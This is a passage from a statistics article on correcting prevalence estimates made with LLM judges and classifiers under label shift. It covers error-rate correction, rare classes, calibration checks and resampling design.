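On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the correction removed most of the bias in GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of six models' win rates. However, the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The test also didn't involve a shift, because the labelled and target samples came from random splits of the same data.

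Raw estimates can be far off in practice. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) estimated how often 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force mentioned four kinds of vulnerability. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on examples from Boston police reports, which GPT-4o-mini had labelled, and ran it five times on each passage of the UK logs. They then reviewed 250 passages themselves, measured how often each model label should have been a different one, and relabelled all the passages at those rates in 10,000 simulations.

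| Vulnerability | Raw estimate | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The raw figure for homelessness was more than three times too high, partly because the model flagged people who were staying in a hotel or hospital. This correction, the third method in the previous table, can work here because the reviewed passages came from the same logs. The same rates could fail on next year's logs if the prevalence changed.

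The choice of passages may also have biased the result. Of the 131 reviewed passages that the model had labelled as showing no mental ill health, 5 should have had a stronger label. Relins and Birks had selected 91 of the 131 because the model flagged possible signs of another vulnerability, and mental ill health may be more common in such passages than in ordinary ones. A miss rate of 5 in 131 adds about 80 incidents to the estimate, or nearly 3 of the 22.9 percentage points.

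Correcting with measured error rates can even make estimates worse when those rates vary within the data. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examined patterns in online conversations, such as how toxicity changes with depth in a thread, and compared automatic toxicity labels with human ones across 113 combinations of labeller and dataset. In 47% of them, correcting with the true overall error rates moved the depth pattern further from the one in the human labels. The median error grew from 53% to 62% of the pattern's size. The correction would have recovered the pattern exactly if each labeller had the same error rates at every depth, so the rates must have varied with depth, as they did with age in the earlier medical test example.

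No correction is possible if the judge never flags anything, because its confusion matrix is singular. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an automated quality check on their company's food-ordering agent that passed 100 out of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The check flagged only crashes and failed hard-coded tests. In a set of 220 conversations, the underlying language model had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check did not use those notes and passed every conversation. The notes might have been usable for estimating the defect rate.

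### Rare classes

For rare classes, the false positive rate matters most. Suppose 0.1% of items violate a policy, and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless items. It flags 1.09% of all items, which is eleven times the true prevalence, and 92% of its flags are false. Inverting the error rates gives exactly 0.1% if we know them exactly, but a small mistake in the false positive rate ruins the estimate:

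| False positive rate used in the correction | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% (true) | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | Below zero |

With 10,000 labelled harmless items, the standard error of this rate is 0.1 percentage points, as large as the prevalence. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about a million such items. If the rate rose from 1.0% to 1.1% in the target, the estimate would again double, even with a million source labels.

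With a rare class, it may be better to spend the human labels on the target directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares two uses of the same number of human labels: measuring a judge's error rates, or estimating the target share without a judge. It assumes that the judge can label unlimited target data and that the labelled and target samples have the same distribution. If the judge is equally accurate on both classes, its formula implies that the accuracy must exceed these values for the judge to give the more precise estimate:

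| True share of the class | Accuracy the judge must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85.4% |
| 1% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% |

For a rare class, the judge's error rate must be roughly below the class's prevalence. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough at any true win rate, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which the paper suggests is an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

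*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples the target distribution every day to estimate the small share of views that go to policy-violating content. A risk score makes suspicious items more likely to enter the sample, and dividing by each item's chance of selection removes the resulting bias. The score therefore doesn't need to be calibrated, and a poor one only makes the estimate less precise. In three policy areas, this method raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times.

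A language model then labels the sample, so the model's errors still matter. Dobi and colleagues measure its error rates by sending a random part of the same sample to human reviewers, so they don't have to assume that rates from another population apply. They usually report the uncorrected prevalence estimate. As a rule of thumb, they correct it once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the bias is almost as large as the smallest change they want to detect.

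### The same ECE with different errors

Even an exact ECE doesn't determine the error in the estimated priors. Here are two miscalibrated versions of the sign classifier, whose correct outputs would be 0.841 and 0.159. Both outputs are off by about 0.059 in each version, so the two versions have the same ECE, whether we compute it from the probability of class 0 or from the confidence:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
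|---|---|---|
| Output for a positive sign | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Output for a negative sign | 0.100 | 0.218 |
| ECE | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Average prediction on the source (true share 0.50) | 0.500 | 0.559 |
| Estimated prior when the true prior is 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Estimated prior when the true prior is 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

The estimates use maximum likelihood, with unlimited target data and with label frequencies as the source priors. Classifier A is overconfident in both directions, so its errors cancel out on the source data. Classifier B always gives class 0 too much probability, and when the true prior is 0.80, the error in its prior estimate is more than three times as large as A's.

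### A checking procedure

Checks directly related to prior estimation can distinguish these classifiers. They need a labelled source sample, split into one part for fitting the recalibration map and measuring error rates, and another for testing. The labels should come from people where possible. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates that when 10% of patients have a disease, labels from a language model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity can make a diagnostic model's measured sensitivity wrong by up to 37 percentage points.

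1. Compare the average prediction for each class with its share of the test part. This detects errors that would produce a false shift when nothing has changed. With 1,000 labelled examples, the standard error for the sign classifier is about 1.2 points, so classifier B's gap of 5.9 points stands out, while classifier A passes. The comparison must use new data, because BCTS and vector scaling force the two figures to agree on the data used for fitting.

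2. Compare the soft confusion matrix with the average of $f_i f_j$, the matrix that the classifier's own probabilities imply. This detects errors that distort small shifts. For classifier A, the entry for class 0 is 0.387 in the measured matrix and 0.410 in the implied one, a difference of about three standard errors with 1,000 examples. To see what this means for the priors, we can compare the gap between the two classes' mean outputs, which is 0.546 according to the labels and 0.640 according to the probabilities. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.85, so maximum likelihood should recover about 85% of a shift. The estimate of 0.76 in the table is indeed 85% of the way from 0.50 to 0.80. With 100 classes, however, the matrix has 10,000 entries, and most of them will be too noisy to check individually.

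3. Resample the test part to artificial class priors, run every candidate estimator on each resample, and record the errors. This measures the combined effect of miscalibration, sampling noise and flaws in the estimator itself, such as the biased count in LEIP. The average signed error shows bias, while the spread shows noise. If the bias remains as the resamples grow, more target data won't fix it.

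4. Repeat this for mild and severe shifts in different directions. The six-input classifier from an earlier section passes the first two checks but is off by 1.5 points after a severe shift, which only a large test sample would reveal.

Alexandari and colleagues provide an example of why severity matters. They changed the share of one MNIST digit to 1% or 90% and kept the other nine digits equally common. With 8,000 labelled and 8,000 target images, the median squared errors of the estimated weights, in thousandths, were:

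| Method | One digit at 1% | One digit at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, uncalibrated | 0.67 | 3.16 |
| Maximum likelihood with BCTS | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Soft RLLS, uncalibrated | 0.57 | 2.98 |

Recalibration reduced the error of maximum likelihood by a factor of eleven after the severe shift but made little difference after the mild one, so a test with only the mild shift would not have shown how much recalibration can matter.

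Passing all four checks is evidence only about the shifts tested. With many classes, nobody can test every combination of priors, so it makes sense to focus on those that could plausibly occur.

### Resampling with or without replacement

Researchers disagree about how to draw the artificial target sets. Alexandari and colleagues sampled with replacement, which lets every set be the same size. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* argues that this can repeat the same examples many times, making the results less robust and the sets unrealistic, especially when the shift is extreme or a class has few examples. It instead samples without replacement and makes each set as large as possible.

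The objection is serious for small classes. Suppose the test part has 50 examples of a class, and we draw 1,000 with replacement so that the class makes up 90%. Each of the 50 examples then appears about 18 times. If the classifier's true recall is 84.1%, its recall on those 50 examples will typically be off by 5 percentage points, and that error carries over to every resample. Treating the 900 draws as independent would give an estimated error of only 1.2 points.

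But taking the largest possible sample without replacement makes the target size depend on the shift. The CIFAR-10 test set in the 2026 paper has about 3,000 images per class. In one severe shift, the most common class makes up 44% of the target, which limits the target to about 6,800 images. In one mild shift, the most common class makes up 13%, which allows about 23,000. Some of the extra error under severe shift may therefore come from having fewer images.

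Fixing the sample size in advance and sampling without replacement avoids both problems. Igiraneza and colleagues did this for their antibody and review datasets, drawing ten target samples at each of 101 evenly spaced priors from 0% to 100%. The sample size can't exceed the number of test examples in the smaller class, since some targets contain only that class. It should be well below that number, or the resamples will be nearly identical.

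Neither method adds information about a class with few examples. Repeating the whole procedure with different splits of the labelled data gives a better idea of how much the results depend on the choice of test examples.

Resamples with exact class counts also leave out the error from random sampling. Igiraneza and colleagues distinguish the prevalence in a sample from the prevalence in the population it was drawn from. If half of the population belongs to a class, the class's share of a random sample of 250 has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. An estimator could therefore recover the sample's share perfectly and still miss the population's share by that much.

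### What source data cannot reveal

None of these checks can detect whether the real target violates the label shift assumption. Resampling changes only how many examples come from each class, so every artificial target satisfies the assumption. An estimator can pass every check and still give a wrong estimate if the disease produces different symptoms this year.

Recalibrating on source data can even worsen calibration when the inputs change. Hekler and colleagues added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions to ImageNet images at five levels of severity. Compared with no recalibration, temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and 0.034 at the fifth. EVA was underconfident on clean images, and the scaling corrected this. But the corruptions reduced accuracy more than confidence, and the original underconfidence would have partly offset that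 error.

Unlabelled target data sometimes reveal the problem, for example when no mixture of the source classes fits the classifier's outputs, or when estimates from different strata disagree. If a mixture does fit, only target labels can show whether the problem is present. A random sample of 100 labelled target examples would estimate a true share of 80% to within about 8 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is enough to detect a large error but not to confirm a precise estimate. The same labels can show whether the classifier's error rates have changed, although a class that makes up 20% of the target would contribute only about 20 examples.
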